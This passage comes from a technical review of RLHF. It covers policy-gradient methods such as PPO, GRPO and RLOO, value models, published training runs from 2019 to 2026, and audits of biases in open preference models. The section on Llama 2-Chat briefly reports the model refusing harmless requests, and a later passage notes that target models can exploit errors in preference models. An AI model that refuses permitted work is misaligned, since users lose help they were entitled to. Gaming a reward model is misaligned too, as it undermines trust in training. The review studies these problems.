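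One weakness of the clipping rule is that it uses a ratio. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a small model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already sometimes solve. The training reward collapsed under the ratio rule but stayed stable when they limited the absolute change in each token's probability instead.

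### Comparing several responses to one prompt

Another way to get a baseline is to sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their scores, with no value model at all. In leave-one-out REINFORCE, or RLOO, the baseline for each response is the average of the others. For $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$,

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

Leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of it, as the proof above requires. GRPO includes it in the average, and also divides by the standard deviation of the group:

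$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \sigma_R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G} \sum_j (R_j - \mu)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward. If four responses get scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87.

| Score | Average of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | Score minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −2 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.53 |
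| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.60 |

The leave-one-out advantages are exactly 4/3 times the score minus the group mean, so including a response's own score in the mean only changes the size of the update. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. Scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 would give the same GRPO advantages as those in the table, so a prompt whose responses hardly differ counts as much as one with large differences, and the division amplifies any noise in the scores along with the signal. Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, omits the division. If every response in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

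GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping but gives every token in a response the same advantage. It also moves the KL penalty from the rewards to a separate term.

### The argument that a pre-trained start is enough

Reinforcement learning researchers used value models because their systems usually started from random weights, and plain REINFORCE was often too noisy to train them. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that this problem largely disappears when training starts from a capable language model.

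Their main reason was that such a model puts most of the probability on only a few tokens at each step. In a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability after the start of the response, and the top 16 had over 90%. The team also tested PPO's safeguards directly. The reward rose steadily as they moved $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, so relying less on the value model helped. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly improved the results.

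They then compared complete methods on summarization and dialogue, using models of about 7 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are the percentage of times GPT-4 preferred the model's response to a reference response.

| Method | Summarization (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE, whole response as one action | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
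| REINFORCE, each token as an action | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The two REINFORCE rows most directly compare the two descriptions of text generation. Treating the response as one action did slightly better each time, so the token-level view brought no benefit here. The large gap between RLOO and PPO on the Llama model is less informative, because the PPO model's responses averaged only about 16 tokens, against 61 for RLOO. This suggests that the PPO run went wrong in a way that better settings might have fixed.

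The approach became standard after DeepSeek used GRPO successfully in 2025 for its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls methods without a value model the default for language models, partly because they need much less memory. It is still unclear why these methods work so well. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) argues that group baselines can't be the whole explanation, because PPO and plain REINFORCE also do unexpectedly well on language models.

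### The case for bringing value models back

The responses in these 2024 experiments were short, but models that reason through maths problems write thousands of tokens. If a solution is correct until its last few steps, GRPO makes all of it less likely, including the correct steps. A good value model could distinguish the correct steps from the wrong ones.

Ordinary value models may not be good enough to do this. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often one fixed model would solve a problem from a partial solution. Larger value models were hardly more accurate, and results varied widely between repeated runs. Shan and colleagues think this is partly because the value model has to produce its estimate in a single pass, which allows too few steps of computation for some predictions. So they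 built one that reasons in text before it gives a number from 0 to 10. Given two possible next steps in a solution, it identified the better one 71% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary value model.

They then used each method to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 50.2% with GRPO, 49.9% with RLOO, 50.4% with an ordinary value model and 51.9% with the reasoning value model. The reasoning value model therefore gave a modest gain, and the ordinary one almost none. Without special training, even GPT-5 estimated the chance of success poorly, because that chance depends on the abilities of the model that will finish the solution.

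Other researchers blame the way people train value models. Qi and colleagues found that an ordinary value model could predict rewards outside the possible range, and that limiting its output to that range stabilized training. They also adopted an existing method for adjusting $\lambda$ to the length of the response. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99, the final score has a weight of about 55% in the first token's advantage when a response has 60 tokens, but only about 0.004% when it has 1,000, so the first token's training signal comes almost entirely from the value model's predictions. With these changes and one response per prompt, their method matched or beat a group method that used 16 responses per prompt and the same total number of responses. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the instability to large, noisy updates to the target model, while *EasyPPO*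 (2026) attributes it to the handling of overlong responses and to uneven noise in the rewards. These explanations could all be partly right.

Some of the largest reported gains come from *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its method, SAO, uses a value model and one response per prompt, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest response in a group. The paper compares SAO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the same clipping rule for both. SAO scored 29.8% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, against 27.0% for GRPO, and led by about 4 points on each of four maths benchmarks. The developers of the open model GLM-5.2 used SAO in training.

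The most systematic comparison suggests that whether PPO or GRPO works better depends on the number of responses in each update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, varied that number across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In single-answer maths, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 responses per update, but GRPO tied or led with 1,024 or more. In computer terminal tasks that took many steps, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 responses, and the methods tied at 2,048. The terminal results come from only one training run per setting.

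Averaging over more responses reduces noise but not bias. A value model also reduces noise but adds some bias, so it helps most when responses are few or the task is long. This fits the earlier results fairly well. Ahmadian and colleagues used batches of 512 to 2,048 short responses, where a value model should add little, while Hou and colleagues used batches of 128 long ones.

Most of the 2026 evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, and it may not carry over to scores from a preference model. Wei and colleagues gave the value model the reference answer or the hidden tests, and open-ended prompts have neither. Qi and colleagues did get better results on a task graded with written criteria, which is closer to human preferences. But for ordinary RLHF with short responses and large batches, the case for omitting the value model still looks strong.

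### User replies, tool results and long conversations

Everything so far assumes one prompt and one response, which Chaudhari and colleagues say they do for simplicity. A prompt can include an earlier conversation, but training then treats those turns as fixed text and scores only the next response.

Scoring a single response can penalize behaviour that helps later in the conversation. Suppose a user asks for help planning a trip without giving a budget. A response that asks about the budget may look worse than a complete itinerary, even if it would lead to a much better plan two turns later. The score reflects that benefit only if the person judging the response imagines how the conversation would continue.

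Adding later turns also introduces chance again, because the next state in a conversation depends on what the person says, as Clay and colleagues note. The same applies when the model runs a program or searches the web, because the result becomes part of the text. Optimizing a whole conversation could easily involve more than 10,000 token choices. Clay and colleagues give a range of 250 to 3,000 actions for earlier high-profile successes of reinforcement learning in games such as Go.

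The policy gradient still works when a conversation includes user replies and tool results. Their probabilities are part of the probability of the whole conversation, but they don't depend directly on the target model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. In practice, training keeps the text from users and tools in the context but computes no loss on it. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes this arrangement for tool results, where neither the target model nor the value model gets a training signal at those positions.

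A value model needs one further adjustment. Its prediction may jump when a tool result arrives, and the target model did not write that text. Hou and colleagues therefore skip over it. For the last token of one turn, they calculate

$$\delta = r + V(\text{first token of the next turn}) - V(\text{last token of this turn})$$

with $V$ here denoting the prediction at the named token. Credit can then pass backwards from a successful ending to the earlier turns that led to it. Hou and colleagues also tried estimating one value for each turn instead of each token, but this worked less well.

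Group methods can also handle several turns by giving one advantage to everything the target model wrote from start to finish. But forming a group requires several attempts from the same starting point. This is feasible for a coding task because software can reset the files and rerun the task, as Wei and colleagues did for terminal tasks of up to 64 turns. A real user can't restart a conversation sixteen times with no memory of the previous attempts, so for live conversations it is much easier to use a value model or another baseline that works with a single attempt.

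## What published training runs did, from 2019 to 2026

A training run has to settle all of these choices together, and it also needs prompts and someone's judgments of the responses. In the early runs, people judged responses written by the model being trained. In 2026, a team at Amazon ran RLHF without collecting any new human judgments, using a preference model that others had released and prompts from an old dataset.

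### Continuations and summaries

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method of Christiano and colleagues to text. Both the target model and the preference model started from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers picked the best of four responses to each prompt, which gave more information for each prompt they read.

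The easier tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. When the model was trained on 5,000 human labels, people preferred its cheerful continuations to the starting model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. Using 20,000 labels brought no improvement. The team suggests that so few labels were enough because pre-trained models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples. People also preferred the model trained on human labels to one trained on the scores of a product-review classifier 77% of the time.

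The models trained to summarize got even better results, but they had mostly learned to copy. Labellers preferred summaries from models trained on 60,000 labels to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. These models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers slightly preferred the source's first three sentences to the models' summaries.

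Copying was partly a sensible response to the instructions, which told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. But this does not explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. The team suspects that some labellers mainly checked for copying, because this is much quicker than checking what a summary means. The labels also reflected a standard that the researchers did not share. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46% of the time (random choices would agree 25% of the time).

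The starting model also affected how much the summarizers copied. GPT-2 already copied occasionally before training, and its copied summaries were accurate, so training made copying more common, roughly as expected from the formula for the optimum. When the team started from the model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, the trained summarizer copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit and 30% for news. However, only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate, and labellers preferred the models that copied.

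For summaries, the team collected labels throughout reinforcement learning, and the software retrained the preference model 19 times as labels arrived. This improved the summaries but made the work much harder. A bug in any component broke the whole process, and the team often noticed bad labels only after training finished. The team recommended collecting labels in large batches instead and keeping the preference model fixed between batches.

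Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed this advice in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and also gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). These figures are for choices between two summaries, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier 46%.

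Their pre-trained models had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned them on Reddit posts and the summaries their authors had written, then started both the target and preference models from these fine-tuned models. The value model started from the preference model. It shared no weights with the target model, so that its updates could not damage the target model early in training.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained using 64,832 comparisons, and people preferred its summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only on human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the improvement came from length, because the models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounts for about a third of the gap between training on human feedback and training on written summaries. After an adjustment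 for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit authors' about 65% of the time.

### From one task to any request

A summarizer can get its prompts from a public collection of posts, but a general assistant needs prompts that resemble what users will ask. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most of them from OpenAI's customers, who had been trying out earlier versions of the model on the company's website. Customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so contractors wrote most of the roughly 13,000 prompts for the demonstration stage, as well as the answers. Contractors also ranked responses to another 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers, which gave somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparison pairs. Reinforcement learning used 31,000 customer prompts.

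The choice of prompts probably mattered a lot. The team also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, with about a million examples from each. People preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. Even the model trained only on contractors' demonstrations did slightly better than these two. The public collections contain many classification and question-answering tasks, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

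People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of those who had. On tasks where a response should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It improved even though the instructions for labelling the training data put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness.

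Reinforcement learning also cost the model some abilities. Scores fell on two reading-comprehension tests, on French-to-English translation and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage. To limit these losses, the team mixed in pre-training text. With $J(\pi)$ for the usual objective on one prompt, training maximized

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[J(\pi)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi(s)\big]$$

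where $D_{\text{pre}}$ is the pre-training text and $\gamma$ sets how much it counts. The KL penalty measures changes only in responses to the training prompts, so it gives no direct protection to what the model does with other text. The added term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. It greatly reduced the losses without much effect on which responses people preferred.

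Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) skipped the demonstration stage in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic's pre-trained models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the target model to behave as if its prompt began with examples of helpful conversations. They also put the preference models through an extra stage of training before training them on the human labels.

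Crowdworkers talked to the assistant and chose between two responses at every turn. In one version of the task they asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The second version taught harmlessness poorly, because it showed the model what to avoid but never showed it a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this.

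For reinforcement learning, the team reused 137,000 prompts from its comparisons and added 369,000 written by a large language model prompted with about ten examples. Training was roughly as efficient on the model-written prompts as on the human ones. This is encouraging for developers with few users, but this comparison does not measure whether the assistant became equally useful to real people.

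The smaller models lost abilities, as InstructGPT had. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their pre-trained versions on standard tests when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did. Anthropic did not mix pre-training text into the RLHF training. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues caution that this preference may not hold for real-world tasks.

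### Repeated rounds of labelling

A preference model learns from responses that people have compared. As the target model improves, its responses become better than most of those, so the preference model has little relevant data for scoring them. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used responses from models fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

Bai and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the process roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, they had crowdworkers talk to the latest target models, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new preference and target models. They began with 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the model trained to imitate its own prompted behaviour. They then collected 52,000 using best-of-N sampling, usually choosing from 16 responses, and 22,000 from models trained with reinforcement learning. The final preference model predicted people's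 choices 74% of the time for the earliest responses but only 67% for the latest, because good responses are harder to tell apart.

The rounds also added data, which could have explained the improvement, so the team trained one model on 44,000 of the early comparisons and another on about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that fresh comparisons help, but it isn't conclusive, because the group of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved.

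Meta used the same approach on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the developers stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. They had examined 180 examples and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as human-written ones, so comparisons seemed a better use of labellers' time. They then collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches.

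Each labeller wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and rated how much better the chosen response was. The preference model used this rating through a margin $m$, which was larger for clearer choices:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

The preference model matched labellers' choices in 81% of new helpfulness comparisons where they considered one response significantly better, but in only 55% where they saw almost no difference.

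Meta trained separate preference models for helpfulness and safety, because the two aims can conflict. Both started from versions of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge. The developers feared that a preference model without that knowledge might reward made-up facts. During PPO, the safety score was used if the prompt was marked as risky or the response scored below a safety threshold, and the helpfulness score was used otherwise.

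The developers trained five successive versions of the RLHF model. For the first four, the 70-billion-parameter model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the developers fine-tuned it on the one that the preference model scored highest. They also trained the smaller models on the large model's best responses. They added PPO on top of this only after the fourth version.

This process could make the model lose abilities. Each version up to the third was trained only on responses from the version before it, and the third was worse at writing rhymes than earlier versions. The developers then included the best responses from all earlier versions, which they say solved the problem, though they give no figures. OpenAI had also reused pre-training text to preserve its model's earlier abilities.

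In a test on about 4,000 prompts, people preferred the largest model's response to ChatGPT's 36% of the time and rated the two as equal 31.5% of the time, so the models were about level. The prompts included no coding or reasoning. Users soon noticed that the model refused some harmless requests, which the overall result had not shown. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* describes refusals to explain how to make spicy mayonnaise and how to "kill" a process (stop a computer program). Many people blamed too much RLHF, but the published comparisons cannot confirm that.

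### Automatically checked answers

Preference models only predict what people will like, even when a developer trains two of them on more than a million comparisons. For a maths problem with a known answer, a program can check the response. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) made such checks a separate stage of training, which they called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The work came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organization, and started from Meta's pre-trained Llama 3.1 models. Training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preferences judged by a language model, then reinforcement learning on checked answers.

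The scores after each stage suggest what it contributed. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to open-ended prompts, the largest model scored 30.4 after supervised fine-tuning, 49.8 after DPO and 51.4 after training on checked answers, so nearly all of the gain came from training on preferences. On MATH, a set of competition problems, DPO lowered the score from 63.4 to 59.9, and training on checked answers then raised it to 67.3. The average across all tests, including safety, rose from 77.5 to 79.6 after DPO and to 80.7 after the final stage. The stages always came in the same order, so these figures do not show what training on checked answers would have achieved without DPO.

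*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a run that relied even less on human judgment. Its reasoning model learned from 200,000 of the pairs mentioned earlier, each containing one response from a large Qwen 3 model and one from a very small one. Neither a person nor an AI judge compared the responses, because the developers assumed the larger model's was better. Further supervised training on the larger model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, but pairing such responses with poor ones helped.

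Reinforcement learning followed, on roughly 100,000 prompts about maths, coding, following precise instructions and general chat. Programs checked the answers where they could, and a language model judged some of the others. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), this stage had no KL penalty. IFEval uses programs to check whether responses follow instructions about things like length and format. At 7 billion parameters, the IFEval score fell from 77.9 to 75.9 with DPO, then rose to 88.2 with reinforcement learning. But DPO also improved some reasoning scores, which shows that preference data can improve more than style. On AIME 2025, a maths competition, the score rose from 57.6 to 62.7 with DPO.

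Papers from 2026 describe a similar split between rule-based checks and preference models. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) calls rule-based checks the dominant way to improve mathematical and logical reasoning, and uses preference models for open-ended prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) favours checks because they take almost no compute and always give the same score to the same answer, whereas a target model can exploit errors in a preference model. The paper recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible, but acknowledges that this mostly cannot be done for general helpfulness.

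A middle approach is to have a language model judge a response against a list of specific criteria, called a rubric, and have software combine the results into a single score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on the quality of the judge. A rubric does spell out the standard, which a preference model would have to infer from choices between responses.

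### An old dataset in a 2026 run

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent account of where a preference model still fits. It describes eight stages of training applied to GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open pre-trained model with 106 billion parameters. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 9 million public examples, and the last was RLHF. The six stages in between used reinforcement learning to train reasoning, coding, instruction following, and tool use for general tasks, coding and search.

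The order reflects how easily the target model could exploit each reward. Mistakes in a preference model do less damage if training relies on it only briefly at the end. The preference model could still improve the target model's answers at that point, because they had become longer without becoming much more useful, and no earlier stage had explicitly checked whether the final answer was harmful or incoherent.

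Chang and colleagues used an open preference model that Skywork had trained from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, rather than building their own. The target and preference models therefore came from different families and differed greatly in size, unlike in the 2019 and 2020 runs. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, the conversations that Anthropic had collected for its 2022 assistant. The target model wrote new responses to these prompts, and the Skywork model scored them. The team did not use the human choices in HH-RLHF for training.

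Training on prompts from the full HH-RLHF set made coding and instruction-following noticeably worse, so the team removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise defective responses, leaving 75,815 of 112,052. A newer dataset, HelpSteer3, had more varied and complex prompts, but the preference model could not score the responses reliably. The preference model's scores rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following declined. Prompts about tool use or complicated instructions were unsuitable for the same reason. The best prompts for this stage were those whose responses the preference model could judge well, not necessarily the hardest or most realistic.

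The team also reduced the scores of overlong responses when those scores were positive. On Arena-Hard v2, which compares models' answers to difficult requests, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. The original developer's trained version of GLM-4.5-Air scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%. The team monitored the preference model's scores on Arena-Hard v2 prompts during training, so the benchmark was not completely separate from development.

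Other abilities changed little. In the team's checks during this stage, scores for maths and instruction-following moved by at most 1.3 points. In a separate set of results, the score on Seal-0, a search benchmark, fell from 54.0 to 51.4, which may be noise.

### Comparing the runs

The table gives the largest model in each run, except for Olmo 3, where it gives the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Run | Target model started from | Preference model started from | Prompts and judgments | Result |
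|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 summarizers, 2019 | pre-trained GPT-2, 774M | the same model | Reddit posts and news; 60,000 human labels | preferred to human-written Reddit summaries 96% of the time, but mostly copied |
| Reddit summarizers, 2020 | fine-tuned summarizer, 6.7B | the same model | Reddit posts; 64,832 human comparisons | preferred to Reddit authors' summaries about 65% of the time after adjusting for length |
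| InstructGPT, 2022 | GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations, 175B | fine-tuned GPT-3, 6B | customers and contractors; human rankings for 33,000 prompts | preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | pre-trained model imitating its prompted behaviour, 52B | pre-trained model after an extra training stage, 52B | crowdworkers and a language model; about 162,000 human comparisons | preferred to professional writers 57% of the time |
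| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | Llama 2 fine-tuned on demonstrations, 70B | versions of the chat model | labellers' own prompts; 1.4 million human comparisons, plus public data | 36% wins and 31.5% ties against ChatGPT |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | fine-tuned Llama 3.1, 405B | none for DPO | public and synthetic prompts; AI judgments, then checked answers | average score up from 77.5 to 80.7 after fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 Think, 2025 | fine-tuned Olmo 3, 7B | none for DPO | public and synthetic prompts; 200,000 strong-weak pairs, then checked and AI-judged answers | AlpacaEval 2 up from 43.9 to 52.1 after fine-tuning |
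| Rufus-Air, 2026 (RLHF stage) | GLM-4.5-Air after seven other stages, 106B | Qwen 3, 8B | 75,815 old prompts; scores from an open preference model | creative writing up from 38.6% to 53.0% |

No two of these runs differ in only one respect, which makes it hard to explain their results. For example, RLHF lowered InstructGPT's HellaSwag score until OpenAI mixed in pre-training text, but it raised the scores of Anthropic's larger models without any such mixing. Any of several differences could be responsible, since the two companies used different pre-trained models, prompts, labellers and penalties, and only OpenAI trained on demonstrations.

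Differences between runs can also be due to chance, and checking this by repeating a run with new human labels is expensive. In the 2019 experiments, the Reddit summarizer trained on 60,000 labels lost to the one trained on 30,000 in 60% of comparisons. The extra labels are unlikely to have made the summarizer worse, and Ziegler and colleagues attributed the result to noise. With only one run for each setting, it is easy to mistake such a difference for a real effect.

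The results also depend on the judge. GPT-4 preferred Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, while human judges, who saw a different set of prompts, were evenly divided. Meta's own preference model favoured Llama 2-Chat even more strongly than GPT-4 did, as expected, because its scores were used to train Llama 2-Chat.

These reports rarely describe failures, and when they do, they often give too little detail to learn from. Chang and colleagues are unusual in naming the prompt sets that made their model worse, and they say that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than controlled tests. If most teams publish only the settings that worked, readers cannot tell how many other settings failed or how sensitive the successful ones were.

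The most widely used models are the least documented. Lambert and colleagues found that, as of November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, had public post-training data. Nearly two years later, Chang and colleagues found that most developers of open models still say little about post-training, with a few exceptions such as Tülu 3. Published work therefore contains much more information about how to run RLHF with open models than about how the leading companies use preference models today.

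## Audits of released preference models

The leading companies keep their preference models private, but smaller teams have released theirs for anyone to examine or train with. Amazon's Rufus-Air run, for example, used one from Skywork. Such a model's scores should reflect the human choices it was trained on, but they may also reflect the language model it started from. Accuracy tests can easily miss this, because two preference models can predict people's choices equally well and still give different scores to responses outside the tests.

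### Scoring every one-word answer

A preference model can score any response, so if responses are short enough, software can score every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for single-token responses, a method they call exhaustive token search. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each preference model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2. This ranks every single-token answer, so the researchers don't have to guess in advance which ones are worth testing.

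The audit applied the method to ten open preference models that did well on RewardBench, a public test of how often preference models pick the better response. Two models from the same developer favored very different words. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "wonder" and "hope". The one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

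The starting model alone explained about 27% of the variation in how closely pairs of preference models agreed. Models with similar RewardBench rankings also agreed, and this similarity explained far more of the variation. When the analysis included both factors, the starting model explained only a little more than ranking did. The two factors are hard to separate in this sample because the three highest-ranked models all started from Gemma.

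Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even as answers to "What is the worst thing ever?" Christian and colleagues suggest that this comes from pre-training, and that the preference models' scores still partly reflect how likely a word is, which their starting models learned to predict. The effect remained after adjusting for positive words being more common in English.

### Love and freedom

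In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether "love" and "freedom" were part of a wider pattern. They gave the same ten preference models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They also used a psychology dictionary that lists words about agency (individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships with others, such as "love" and "family").

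When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. This reversal rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that each family gives certain words high scores whatever the question. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, so the two families still overlapped a lot.

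The contrast is also relative, because both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had, on average, more communion words (such as "love") than agency words (such as "freedom") among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

A second dictionary, which covers five kinds of moral concern, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher under both questions, which looks more like a general tendency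 to score those words highly than a value.

### The same difference in the language models

Comparing released models can't show where a difference comes from. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones had at most 8 billion, and their developers used different data and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore tested the language models themselves. They measured the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions, and found the same split, including the reversal.

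They found it both in the versions that Meta and Google had trained to follow instructions and in the versions that had only been pre-trained. Preference models usually start from the instruction-following versions, but if they had checked only those, the companies' own later training could have been the cause.

They also treated the log-ratio of two language models' probabilities as a score, as DPO does. Tokens that neither model would write can have very large log-ratios, so they weighted each one by the token's average probability under the two models. To test this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and the measure identified all ten. They then compared the original Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B. Of the 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored furthest towards Llama, and "Love" scored furthest towards Gemma apart from a formatting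 symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. These pairings all used the question about the greatest thing ever.

### Identical training from two starting models

The strongest evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Christian and colleagues trained preference models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same comparisons and settings, saving a copy every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then levelled off without closing. The Gemma-based model's rankings rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model's rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

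They repeated the experiment with different amounts of data from another collection. The source made little difference, but the amount did.

| Starting models | Comparisons used | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | mostly gone |
| Llama and Qwen | up to 106,000 | remained |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team | more than 630,000 | remained, and was large |

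Qwen 2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. During training on the Skywork data, the gap between it and the other two did not narrow and may have widened. So 100,000 comparisons are not always enough to remove a starting model's influence.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. The other team's method keeps the language model's original output layer and penalizes the preference model for losing its ability to generate text. This could preserve the starting model's leanings along with its language skills, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would fail with ordinary training.

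The controlled experiment used small models and LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might close the gap with fewer comparisons. Still, many of the best open preference models were trained on Skywork's collection, which is smaller than the amount that closed the gap between Llama and Gemma. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat far exceeded that amount, but the experiment doesn't show how so large a collection would affect other traits or model families.

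The small number of model families is a problem for audits generally. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five released preference models for social bias, and all but InternLM2-7B-Reward came from Llama or Mistral models. When nearly every model in a sample has the same ancestry, auditors can mistake a trait of Llama for a trait of preference models in general.

### Biases that come from the comparisons

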